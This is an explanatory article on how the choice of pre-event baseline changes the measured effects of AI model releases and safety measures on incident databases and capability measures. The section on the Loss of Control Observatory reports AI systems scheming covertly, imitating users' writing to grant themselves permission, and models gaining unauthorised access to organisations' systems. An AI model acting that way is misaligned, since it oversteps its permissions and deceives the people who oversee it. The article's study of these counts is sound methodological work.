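# How the choice of pre-event baseline shapes the measured effects of AI releases and safety interventions

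## What a baseline is and which series are at stake

A baseline is an estimate of the values a series of measurements would have taken if some event had not happened. Analysts build it from data from before the event. The event may be the release of a new AI model or a safety intervention, such as a filter, a law or a pause in training. The series may be a count of harmful incidents or a measure of how capable the best models are. Anyone who claims that a release raised incidents, or that a safeguard lowered them, relies on a baseline, even if they don't state it.

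Suppose a database records 10, 14, 20, 28 and 40 incidents in five successive years, then an event occurs and the sixth year's count is 50. Whether the event seems to have raised the count depends on how the earlier years are used to predict the sixth. Their average is 22.4, and 50 is 2.2 times that. But the count was already climbing. A straight line fitted to the five years predicts 44.6 for the sixth, and 50 is 12% above that. The counts also fit steady growth of about 41% a year, which predicts about 56, and 50 is 11% below that.

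| Baseline | Expected in year six | Observed minus expected | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five years | 22.4 | +27.6 | Rise to 2.2 times |
| Straight line | 44.6 | +5.4 | 12% rise |
| Constant percentage growth | 56.3 | −6.3 | 11% fall |

All three answers use the same six counts. They differ only in the expected value, because the effect of an event is a subtraction:

effect = observed − expected

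Dividing the result by the expected value turns it into a percentage.

Nobody can observe the expected value, because the event took place and there is no sixth year without it. Better record-keeping would only make the 50 more exact. In a medical trial, researchers deal with this by giving the treatment to some patients and comparing them with others who don't get it. When a model goes on sale to the whole world on one day, there is no comparable group without it. The analyst therefore has to assume an expected value, and can check that assumption only indirectly.

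An effect can be a change in a series' level, its slope, or both. Suppose the straight line is the right baseline, so that the expected counts for years six, seven and eight are 44.6, 52.0 and 59.4. If the observed counts are 50.0, 57.4 and 64.8, the series has jumped by 5.4 and then kept growing by 7.4 a year, which is a level change. If the series instead starts to grow by 10 a year, the gap widens by 2.6 every year, which is a slope change. A single observation after the event, like the 50 above, is not enough to tell which kind of change occurred.

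### Where the incident counts come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, is a public archive of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Contributors send in a source, usually a news article, and a human editor decides what to do with it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event with an alleged harm or near harm, and to exclude cases where that harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. One incident can have many articles attached to it, so a story that runs for months should still count once. Editors date the incident by the event itself and use the publication date only as a last resort.

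Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly number had stayed under 100 until 2022. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 1,460 incidents for the whole database. By late September 2026, the newest entry was number 1697, but this is an identifier rather than a total, because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

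These yearly counts are not final. The entries that the AI Incident Database added in September 2026 included a Kansas police officer's misuse of licence-plate cameras, which the press had reported in 2022, and a knife attack in Zürich from October 2024. With delays this long, the counts for the years before an event can keep rising long after an analyst has used them as a baseline.

The count also depends on who submits reports and which rules decide what is counted. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues tallied, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so the series could plausibly move if a few people started or stopped submitting. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with rules added over time. The second version of its guide, dated 1 October 2026, allows a record for a whole campaign of harm alongside records for single incidents within it, where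 both are useful, so one wave of scams may add one incident to the count or several.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automatic collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident enters in roughly this way:

- A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups the articles into events and passes on those with a link to AI.
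- A small language model throws out events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, hazards, where it plausibly could have, and unrelated news.
- The same procedure then runs on the individual articles, and if most of them point to a different label, the event takes that label.
- Another model compares the event with the most similar ones already in the monitor and merges those that belong together.

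The OECD's broader monitor records far more incidents. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326, and Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in total. Some events are counted more than once. The pipeline gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This reduced a nearly tenfold rise to a threefold one, with too few cases to establish a trend.

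The monitor's method has also changed. Until November 2024 it used an older kind of text classifier, trained on 766 examples of AI incidents and 996 of other news, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. Language models now do the sorting. The OECD set out to relabel the older entries with the new method, which should help, but an analyst who sees a break in the series around that month has good reason to suspect the change in method first.

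Under *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, manufacturers testing self-driving cars on public roads had ten days to report any collision that damaged property or injured or killed someone, even if the damage was minor and the press did not cover it. These reports are public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had received 915 by 9 January 2026 (California DMV, 2026), and *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 970, dated from October 2014 to March 2026. Public records of this kind are rare for AI. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models also require some companies to report serious incidents, but, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, neither requires the reports to be made public.

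The collision reporting rules have also changed. Since 28 April 2026, the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) have called for a five-day report, updates and monthly reports, in line with a federal order on crash reporting. They apply to vehicles in commercial deployment as well as those in testing. A jump in reports from May 2026 onwards could therefore come from the new rules alone. The rules also require manufacturers to report the miles their vehicles travel, which will make collision counts easier to interpret.

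### What a count is made of

A raw incident count mixes several quantities. Mengesha and colleagues name the frequency of harm per use, the amount of use, which they call exposure, and the chance that someone notices the harm and reports it. As a simplified product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance of being reported

An event can change how a model behaves, how many people use it and how much press coverage it gets, and these changes can push the number of recorded incidents in different directions. A new model might refuse dangerous requests more reliably than its predecessor but attract twice as many users and more press coverage. Each conversation would then be safer, while the number of recorded incidents would rise. Safety measures can also raise that number. A law that requires companies to report incidents should do so if companies obey it.

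Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, which gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations grew by a factor of 1.7, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33% because use tripled.

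Over the same two years, the matching entries in the AIID rose from 2 to 12. In the product above, use tripled and harm per use fell to 0.56 times its earlier level, which leaves a rise of about 3.6 times in the chance of harm being reported. This last figure is very rough, because half of the 12 entries for 2025 were safety tests or general accounts rather than individual cases, and the database mostly captures conversations that ended in physical harm.

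The estimates of harm and use are also uncertain. They extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, assuming that about 60% of its replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025 and about 8% from October. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of this kind, harm per use fell while use grew in 59% of their simulations, both rose in 10%, and the rest were inconclusive.

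Use can change sharply from one year to the next even without a new release. Companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California drove 4,498,066 miles in the year to November 2024, down from more than 9 million the year before, SCVNews reported. They drove more than 9 million again the following year, according to California DMV (2026). If the number of collisions had stayed the same in all three years, the rate per mile would have roughly doubled and then halved.

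An incomplete count can still be used to measure percentage change. If a database records one case in a hundred both before and after an event, the undercount doesn't affect the percentage change. Mengesha and colleagues make this argument for comparing trends rather than absolute numbers. It holds only while the chance of a case being reported stays the same, and a well-publicised release is the kind of event that might change it.

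### Two measures of progress

The other kind of series tracks what AI systems can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. Its researchers estimate how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run a model on the same tasks, fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A time horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take more or less time than that, and it may still fail at some shorter tasks.

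Horizons are measured in human working time, so their ratios are meaningful. Growth is usually expressed as a doubling time, which treats a step from half an hour to one hour as equal to a step from eight hours to sixteen, although the second adds sixteen times as many minutes. The choice between a straight line and constant percentage growth therefore arises again here, and it has much larger consequences when the horizon doubles several times within the period under study.

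The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model. The statistical method jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, which puts models on one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests. The index's unit and zero are both arbitrary, so a model with a score of 150 is not 25% more capable than one with 120. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and analysts describe the trend in points per year.

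Neither measure depends on how many people use a model or whether newspapers cover it, though both depend on which tests they include. Unlike a monthly count, they gain a new value only when someone tests a new model. Analysts mostly follow the frontier, the highest value any model has reached so far, which can stay flat but cannot fall. A pause in training would appear as a longer wait for the next increase, and until that increase came, it would look the same as an ordinary gap between releases.

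## Comparing with the average before the event

The simplest baseline is the average of the pre-event window. An analyst adds up the counts from before the event, divides by the number of months, and takes the result as the count to expect in each later month:

expected count per month = total before the event ÷ number of months before the event

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2026) publishes a baseline of this kind with its rail statistics. Canadian railways had 67 accidents in July 2026, 12% more than the 60 in July 2025 but 11% fewer than the July average of 75 for 2021 to 2025. If little has changed on the railways, the five-year average is the better guide, because a single year can be unusually good or bad. The gap between the two baselines is larger for rare events. In the first seven months of 2026, there were 25 main-track derailments of six or more cars, 2.5 times the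 10 in the same period of 2025 but about 1.6 times the five-year average of 16. Comparing July with July also avoids mistaking seasonal differences for a change in safety.

The average before the event is easy to check and works as a baseline even with only a few observations. Comparing with it assumes that the series had no trend, which readers can judge from the earlier counts.

When the series really was flat, the average also predicts better than more elaborate methods. Suppose an analyst has five yearly counts that vary at random around a constant level. A straight line fitted to them will slope up or down by chance, and projecting it into the sixth year extends that slope. The line's estimate of the expected count for that year has a standard error, or typical error, 2.3 times that of the average.

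An average also gives a rough idea of how much a count varies by chance. If accidents happen independently, a monthly count that averages 75 will typically differ from that average by about the square root of 75, or 9. July 2026 had 67 accidents, only 8 below the average, so its count isn't evidence that the railways have become safer. Counts of AI incidents probably vary more than this, since one widely read story can prompt several similar reports.

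The case for the average is therefore strong for a flat series. Few series of AI incidents are flat.

### The OECD monitor before and after ChatGPT

Raghupathi, Ren and Kulkarni (2026), in *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, compared the OECD monitor's incident counts before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In October 2024, they collected 3,494 incidents dated from January 2014 to that month. The OECD replaced its classifier shortly afterwards, so that change cannot explain their result.

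Raghupathi and colleagues placed 1,288 incidents in the 107 months before the release and 2,206 in the 23 months after it, or 12.0 a month before and 95.9 a month after. That is an 8.0-fold increase, but they report a 4.6-fold increase throughout. They do not explain how they reached that number, though it may come from dividing the lengths of the two windows, since 107 ÷ 23 is 4.65.

The yearly counts in the same paper raise a larger problem:

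| Year | Incidents | Year | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 | 2020 | 423 |
| 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 512 |
| 2016 | 67 | 2022 | 634 |
| 2017 | 134 | 2023 | 892 |
| 2018 | 245 | 2024 (to October) | 198 |
| 2019 | 349 | | |

These add up to the right total of 3,494, but they do not fit the split at ChatGPT's release. The years 2014 to 2021 alone contain 1,770 incidents, more than the 1,288 that are supposed to cover the whole period up to November 2022. Even if all 634 incidents in 2022 had happened in December, the period after the release would contain 1,724 incidents, not 2,206. If the 2022 incidents were spread evenly over the year, the averages would be about 22 a month before the release and 50 a month after it, a ratio of 2.3.

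The paper's numbers therefore support a rise to 8.0, 4.6 or 2.3 times the earlier average, depending on which ones a reader uses. A smaller oddity is that the text describes the 2019 count as covering only six months. It also cites the 198 incidents of 2024 as a sign of "continued high reporting rates", although they come to about 20 a month, compared with 74 in 2023 and 53 in 2022.

Raghupathi and colleagues say in their limitations that they cannot establish that ChatGPT caused the increase. They name wider media coverage and general advances in AI as other possible causes, and warn that the monitor favours well-known companies. Elsewhere they are less careful and write that the increase and the change in vocabulary show a clear inflection point at ChatGPT's release.

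Their own sorting of incidents by topic gives some reason for doubt. At the old rate of 12.0 a month, there would have been about 277 incidents in the 23 months after the release, so the apparent excess is about 1,930. They ran two topic models, and the one with the larger ChatGPT and generative AI group put only 375 incidents in that group for the whole period since 2014. Even if all 375 came after the release, they would make up less than a fifth of the excess. Adding every incident in that model's deepfake group would bring the share to about 45%. ChatGPT could still have led journalists to write more about AI of every kind, and some of those articles would have entered the monitor as incidents. But that would be an effect on reporting, and only indirectly on harm.

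The OECD describes its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as a monitor of media discourse. The monitor reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they have attracted more attention. This again suggests that much of the rise in the raw count follows the volume of writing about AI.

### What steady growth produces without any event

Even if Raghupathi and colleagues' figures are correct, the rise from 12.0 incidents a month before ChatGPT's release to 95.9 after it would not show that the release had any effect. A series that was already growing shows a similar rise wherever an analyst splits it.

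The reason is that the windows are far apart. The middle of the 107 months before the release falls in June 2018, and the middle of the 23 months after it falls in November 2023. Comparing the two averages is therefore roughly like comparing one month with another 65 months later. The comparison counts any growth between those months as an effect of the release, including growth before ChatGPT existed.

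For a series with a constant percentage growth, a short calculation gives the exact size of the error. Let c be the count in the first month after the event, and let q be the factor by which the count grows each month. The window after the event has b months, with counts of c, cq, cq² and so on. The window before it has a months, with counts, going backwards, of c/q, c/q² and so on. Summing each series and dividing by its number of months gives the two averages:

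average after = c × (q^b − 1) ÷ [b × (q − 1)]

average before = c × (1 − q^(−a)) ÷ [a × (q − 1)]

When one average is divided by the other, c and (q − 1) cancel. If the series doubles every D months, then q = 2^(1/D), and the result is:

ratio = (a ÷ b) × (2^(b/D) − 1) ÷ (1 − 2^(−a/D))

With the windows of the ChatGPT comparison, a is 107 and b is 23. For a series that doubles every 16 months, the ratio is 4.65 × 1.71 ÷ 0.99, which is 8.0. This is the same ratio that the stated totals give, and nothing at all happened to this series at the dividing date. Other growth rates give other ratios:

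| Doubling time of the unbroken series | Average after ÷ average before |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.9 |
| 16 months | 8.0 |
| 24 months | 4.6 |
| 36 months | 3.0 |
| 60 months | 2.0 |

The value of 4.6 for a doubling time of 24 months happens to match the figure that Raghupathi and colleagues report. An uninterrupted series growing at an ordinary rate can reproduce either ratio.

In the monitor's yearly counts, incidents rose from 12 in 2014 to 634 in 2022, doubling every 17 months on average. Most of that growth came early, however. Between 2020 and 2022 the count rose by half, which is a doubling time of about 41 months. Because of this slowdown and the faults already described, the figures cannot show that the whole rise after ChatGPT would have happened anyway. But they do show that the series was far from flat, so it did not meet the one condition this baseline requires.

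Shorter windows reduce the error. When both windows have the same length, the formula simplifies to 2^(b/D), so a series that doubles every 16 months gives a ratio of 2.7 for 23-month windows and 1.3 for six-month windows. Six-month windows therefore still show a 30% rise even if the event had no effect, and averages over so few months are more affected by chance. Trend models instead estimate the growth and project it forward.

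### The Loss of Control Observatory's July count

The Loss of Control Observatory collects cases in which AI systems act against their users' intentions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method as open-source intelligence, which means finding evidence in public material. The observatory uses posts on X in which users describe what an AI system did, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

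A case counts if there is clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or makers did not intend. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report, gives the example of systems that imitated their users' writing style to grant themselves permission to act.

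The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) that the Observatory recorded 306 cases in July 2026, up 94% from 158 in June. Newspapers presented this as a near doubling. That claim uses a single month as its baseline, so the size of the rise depends as much on June's count as on July's.

A longer average can be estimated only roughly. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports a total of 1,664 cases by 9 August and an average of 11.3 a day over the 30 days to 7 August. At that rate, there were about 102 cases in the first nine days of August. Subtracting these and July's 306 leaves about 1,256 cases up to the end of June.

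It is uncertain how many months the 1,256 cases cover. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) attributes more than 1,600 cases to 2026 alone, which would mean the 1,256 cover six months. But The News International says monitoring began the previous November, and if the running total starts then, they cover eight months.

| Baseline for July | Expected cases | July's 306 compared with it |
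|---|---|---|
| June alone | 158 | 1.9 times |
| January to June, if the total covers only 2026 | about 209 | 1.5 times |
| November to June, if the total goes back to 2025 | about 157 | 1.9 times |

If the total covers only 2026, June was an unusually quiet month, which explains much of the near doubling. If it starts in November, June was an ordinary month and the near doubling is a reasonable measure of the increase. July is above the average in both cases, but determining how far above requires the separate monthly counts. Those would also show whether the counts were already rising, in which case either average would be too low a baseline.

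Even a reliable rise in these counts would not show that AI systems misbehaved more often in July. A case enters the Observatory's data only if a user notices it and posts about it, so the data are partial, as Știrile ProTV points out. Users had several reasons to notice and post that month. CERT-EU, the computer security service of the EU's institutions, included in its July briefing Anthropic's disclosure of three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to organisations' systems. On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) described several cases, made public in the preceding weeks, of advanced models breaking out of their limits and acting against real systems. Users who had read about these cases would probably be quicker to recognise odd behaviour in an AI system and more likely to post about it.

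Other databases do little to separate the two explanations. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers between May and July, or about 49 a month. Editors assign these numbers when they add an incident, often long after it happened, so the total doesn't show whether July was worse than June. Publicity can also add to a count directly. The OECD monitor, for example, has a separate incident entry for the news that the Observatory's number had nearly doubled, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

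### When a measure follows a bad spell

Growth makes the average a poor baseline for judging a release. Safety measures pose another problem, because people tend to introduce them just after things have gone badly. An unusually bad month is usually bad partly by chance, so the count will probably fall back towards its normal level the next month whether or not anyone intervenes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

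Its size depends on how closely one month's count follows the last. For a series without a trend, a simple approximation is:

expected next count = average + r × (latest count − average)

Here r is the correlation between one month's count and the next month's. Suppose incidents average 100 a month, r is 0.2, and one month has 150. The expected count for the next month is 110. A company that introduces a new filter at the end of the bad month can expect a 27% fall even if the filter does nothing.

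The classic example comes from road safety. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) examined a policy that Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced on 23 December 1955, near the end of a year in which 324 people died on Connecticut's roads. Drivers convicted of speeding would lose their licences for 30 days on a first offence, 60 days on a second and indefinitely on a third. The authorities enforced the policy, and suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. Road deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the programme with saving 40 lives, a reduction of 12.3%.

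Ribicoff's baseline was the single year 1955. Campbell and Ross plotted deaths from 1951 to 1959 and found that 1955 had the most. Deaths then fell by 40, which was less than half the rise just before and only slightly more than the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958. Campbell and Ross argued that the high number of deaths in 1955 had probably caused the crackdown, so some fall in 1956 was to be expected even without it.

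Comparing 1956 with the average of the earlier years would have reversed the governor's conclusion. Campbell and Ross show those years in a graph, and their description of the rises and falls sets an upper limit on each year's deaths. Deaths in 1954 must have been below 244, and the average for 1951 to 1955 must have been below 276. The 284 deaths in 1956 were 12% fewer than in 1955 but more than the five-year average.

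The crackdown may still have worked. Deaths kept falling every year until 1959. Regression to the mean can explain a return to normal after an extreme year, but it does not readily explain three further years of decline. Campbell and Ross also compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts, adjusting for population. Deaths fell in all five states in 1956, and they fell more in Rhode Island than in Connecticut, although Rhode Island had no such crackdown. Over the next three years, however, the death rate climbed steadily in Rhode Island and kept falling in Connecticut, and the gap between Connecticut and the other four states combined widened.

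The statistical tests were inconclusive. The statistician Gene Glass analysed the monthly deaths and found a drop in Connecticut that was not quite significant, even at the lenient 10% level. In the test he considered most powerful, which compared Connecticut's change with that of each neighbouring state, a difference that large had a 5% to 7% probability of arising by chance. Campbell and Ross concluded that there had been a lasting reduction in deaths, but no clear proof that the crackdown had caused it.

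Campbell and Ross contrast the crackdown with a tornado or an earthquake, whose timing does not depend on earlier statistics. ChatGPT's release is like the earthquake in this respect, since OpenAI did not time it to follow a peak in AI incidents. A safety measure adopted in response to the Observatory's July count would be like the crackdown. If the average for the earlier months of 2026 really was 209, a return to that level would be a 32% fall from July, and people could credit the measure for that fall even if it had no effect.

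A longer window protects against this mistake because one extreme month has little weight in an average of many. If a year contains eleven months with 100 incidents each and one with 150, the average is 104. But in a growing series, a longer window also adds older months with fewer incidents, which makes the baseline too low. An analyst who uses an average to judge a safety measure may therefore have to choose between a short window, whose average is inflated by the latest crisis, and a long one, whose average is out of date after years of growth.

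## Projecting the earlier trend forward

When a series was already growing before an event, an analyst can credit the event only with the departure from that growth. In an interrupted time series analysis, the analyst fits a trend to the pre-event window, extends it past the event to serve as the baseline, and subtracts this baseline from the values that followed.

Public health researchers often use this design when a policy reaches a whole population on one day and leaves no untreated group, as a public model release does. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) illustrates it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Monthly counts for Sicily show about 5.5% fewer hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar events in 2005 than in 2004. But admissions had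 been rising before the ban, and after it they were 11% below the projected trend. When the earlier trend is rising, a simple before-and-after comparison understates a fall, just as it overstates a rise.

The design works best when the event has a clear starting date and the outcome responds soon afterwards or after a known delay. Its main weakness is that the estimated effect includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. For example, Italian hospitals had been introducing a new diagnostic test for heart damage since 2000, which could have changed the number of recorded cases.

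### One equation for both periods

Analysts usually fit the trends before and after the event together, in a segmented regression:

Y = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·time since event

Y is the count in a given month. The variable "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. "Time since event" stays at 0 until the event and then counts the months.

| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b0 | Level of the series at time zero |
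| b1 | Change per month before the event |
| b2 | Level change at the event |
| b3 | Slope change, added to b1 after the event |

The baseline is b0 + b1·time, and the estimated effect k months after the event is b2 + b3·k. Suppose a series starts at 40 incidents a month (b0) and grows by 2 a month (b1). An event in month 24 raises the monthly count by 10 at once (b2) and by 3 more each month after that (b3). Six months after the event, the baseline is 40 + 2 × 30 = 100 and the estimated effect is 10 + 3 × 6 = 28, so the fitted value is 128.

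A common variant of the equation multiplies b3 by the total time since the start of the series, instead of the time since the event. It produces the same lines, but b2 measures the gap between them at month 0. In the example, b2 becomes 10 − 3 × 24 = −62. Anyone who took this for the immediate effect would report a fall of 62 incidents when there was a rise of 10. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies*, a survey of research on the use of medicines, found this error in 15 of the 60 studies that reported and interpreted their equation. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2024) derives the difference between the two versions of the equation.

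If the equation includes both b2 and b3, the baseline depends only on data from before the event. If the analyst leaves out b3, the two periods share a slope, and data from after the event also affect the baseline. This makes the estimate more precise if the slope didn't change but biases it if it did. Lopez Bernal and colleagues left out b3 because earlier evidence suggested that the acute effects of smoke on the heart disappear quickly. Wang and colleagues kept it when they analyzed the same ban and found no sign of a slope change. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the form of the effect before looking at the results, because choosing whichever form fits best makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect.

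*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The researchers tracked the daily emotional tone of posts and the share of each topic on a Reddit forum for people with AI companions. Reddit limits each query to 1,000 posts, so they collected the highest-scoring and newest posts, then added more through individual users. They collected the data between October and December 2025, when the newest posts would mostly date from after the release. Popular posts may therefore make up a larger share of the data from before the release than after it, which alone could produce a break in the series.

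### Counts that grow by a percentage

A straight line suits a series that gains the same number of incidents each month. For counts that grow by a percentage, analysts usually model the logarithm of the expected value instead:

log(expected count) = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·time since event + log(use)

A straight line in logarithms means constant percentage growth. This assumption raised the expected next value in the series 10, 14, 20, 28, 40 from about 45 to about 56. The coefficients now act as multipliers. If b1 is 0.05, the count grows by 5.1% a month before the event, because e^0.05 is 1.051. If b2 is 0.2, the event immediately raises the count by 22%. If b3 is −0.02, growth afterwards slows to about 3% a month. The jump and the slowdown cancel after ten months, since 0.2 − 0.02 × 10 = 0. After that the count is below its baseline, so the event counts as harmful at six months and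 beneficial at a year.

The last term, log(use), is an offset, so its coefficient is fixed at 1. It turns the equation into a model of incidents per mile or per conversation. Lopez Bernal and colleagues used Sicily's population in this way. An analyst without data on use has to leave the term out, and the baseline then includes any growth in use.

A count model also needs an assumption about chance variation. The simplest, the Poisson model, sets the variance equal to the mean, so a month with 100 expected incidents has a standard deviation of 10. Real counts usually vary more, and analysts often use the negative binomial model, which adds a term:

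variance = mean + a × mean²

The data determine a. If a is 0.05, the variance for 100 expected incidents is 600 and the standard deviation is 24.5. A month with 130 incidents would be surprising under the Poisson model but fairly ordinary under this one. A model of AI incident counts probably needs the extra term, since reports tend to arrive in clusters.

### When neighbouring months are alike

Ordinary regression treats each month as a separate piece of evidence. In practice, a month above the trend often follows another, perhaps because a news story runs on or a busy contributor keeps submitting. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. In its simplest form, each month's departure from the trend carries over a fraction r of the previous month's:

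departure this month = r × departure last month + new random variation

When the autocorrelation r is positive, the months partly repeat one another, so the series contains less information than the same number of independent months. For the average of a long series, the true variance is about (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r) times the value from ordinary regression. If r is 0.5, this factor is 3, so 60 months are worth about 20 independent ones and the standard error should be 1.7 times as large. An effect that seemed to be 2.6 standard errors from zero, and so very unlikely to be chance, is then only 1.5 away, which is weak evidence. The factor is different for a change in level or slope, but ignoring positive autocorrelation still makes the standard errors too small.

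In *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, Brogly and McElroy (2025) measured 175 features of language, such as the frequency of pronouns, in 451 million headlines and links. They averaged each feature by day and tested it for a change in trend after the releases of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. They used ordinary regression without correcting for autocorrelation, mainly because of limits on time and computer memory. Thirteen features passed their tests. Another 91 changed after one of these releases, but Brogly and McElroy discarded them because the same tests had found changes after earlier models, including Gopher, which the public could not use. Uncorrected autocorrelation can make standard errors too small, which could explain many of these results, as could curved trends in the language of news. Even with correct standard errors, about 9 of 175 unchanged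 features would pass a 5% test by chance, so 13 is weak evidence that the chatbots changed how headlines are written.

Several methods correct for autocorrelation, the similarity between neighbouring observations, and they often give different results. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues' *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (2021) applied six methods to each of 190 series from a random sample of published public health studies. All six fitted the same kind of segmented line but differed in how they estimated it and how they allowed for autocorrelation.

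For each pair of methods, Turner and colleagues counted how often one found a statistically significant effect, at the 5% threshold, and the other did not. Depending on the pair, the methods disagreed in 3% to 21% of series for the level change and in 6% to 25% for the slope change. The widest disagreement on the level change was between the Newey–West method, which keeps the ordinary least squares estimates but adjusts their standard errors, and a version of restricted maximum likelihood (REML) with an extra correction for short series. Newey–West alone found a significant level change in 20% of series, while the corrected REML method alone found one in only 1%.

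Some of these disagreements are less serious than they sound, because results just inside and just outside the 5% threshold provide almost the same evidence. But an analyst who tries several methods and reports the most favourable could often get a different headline result from the same data. Turner and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method in advance.

Correcting for autocorrelation is unreliable in short series. REML gave a median autocorrelation of 0.20, while two other methods gave about 0.05, and all three tended to give negative values in series with fewer than about 12 points. With fewer than 48 points, the data usually couldn't show whether the autocorrelation was positive or negative. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) cites simulations in which ordinary regression did better than the corrected methods in series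 with fewer than 12 points. Yearly AI incident counts have about ten points, so they fall below that threshold.

### A trend that can drift

A segmented regression has a fixed slope before the event, and any wandering of the series counts as noise. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, proposed a baseline whose level and slope can both change gradually:

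observed value = level + seasonal pattern + noise

next level = level + slope + small random change

next slope = slope + small random change

The analysis then runs as follows:

1. The analyst chooses the parts of the model and sets prior beliefs about how large the random changes are likely to be.
2. A computer fits the model to the pre-event window and draws thousands of combinations of levels, slopes and sizes of random change that are consistent with the data and the priors.
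3. For each combination, it simulates how the series might have continued without the event.
4. It subtracts each simulated series from the observed one, which gives thousands of estimates of the effect in every month.
5. The middle 95% of those estimates form an interval for the effect. Adding up the months in each simulation gives an interval for the total.

The model can also include other series that the event did not affect.

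The interval widens quickly with time after the event because the slope can keep changing. If the slope changes each month by a random amount of typical size s, these changes alone produce a typical error of about 22 × s after 12 months and 66 × s after 24, almost three times as much. If the slope were fixed, the error from misestimating it would only double over the same period.

A model that lets the slope drift better reflects how little an old trend reveals about the distant future, but its results depend on the priors. If the priors allow very little drift, the projection is close to a straight line. If they allow a lot, the interval may be so wide that almost no effect could be detected. A long monthly series can show how much the slope usually drifts, but a dozen observations are mostly too few, so the analyst's prior beliefs largely determine the result.

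### The shape of the trend

Any projection also requires choosing the shape of the trend, such as a straight line or constant percentage growth. Different shapes can fit the pre-event window about equally well but give different projections soon after it.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues show how much the measured effect can depend on the shape of the projected trend, using Dutch primary school pupils' maths scores from before and after the COVID-19 school closures. Pupils in one group had eight tests each, three of them after the first closure. With a straight trend, the slope change after the closure was −7.34, which suggests that pupils were learning more slowly than before. With a curved trend, which allows for pupils learning less each year as they get older, the slope change was +24.78, so learning appeared to have sped up relative to the expected slowdown.

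The two results had opposite signs, but each was very precise under its own model. The standard errors were only 0.13 and 0.28, because the data covered more than 42,000 pupils. More pupils would reduce these errors further without showing which shape was right. The curved model fitted the scores better, but van Leeuwen and colleagues considered its estimates unstable, possibly because only three tests followed the first closure. In a second group of pupils, allowing for a curve changed the result much less, from −13.47 to −9.04. Van Leeuwen and colleagues report that other researchers recommend minimums of six, eight or twelve observations before and after the event.

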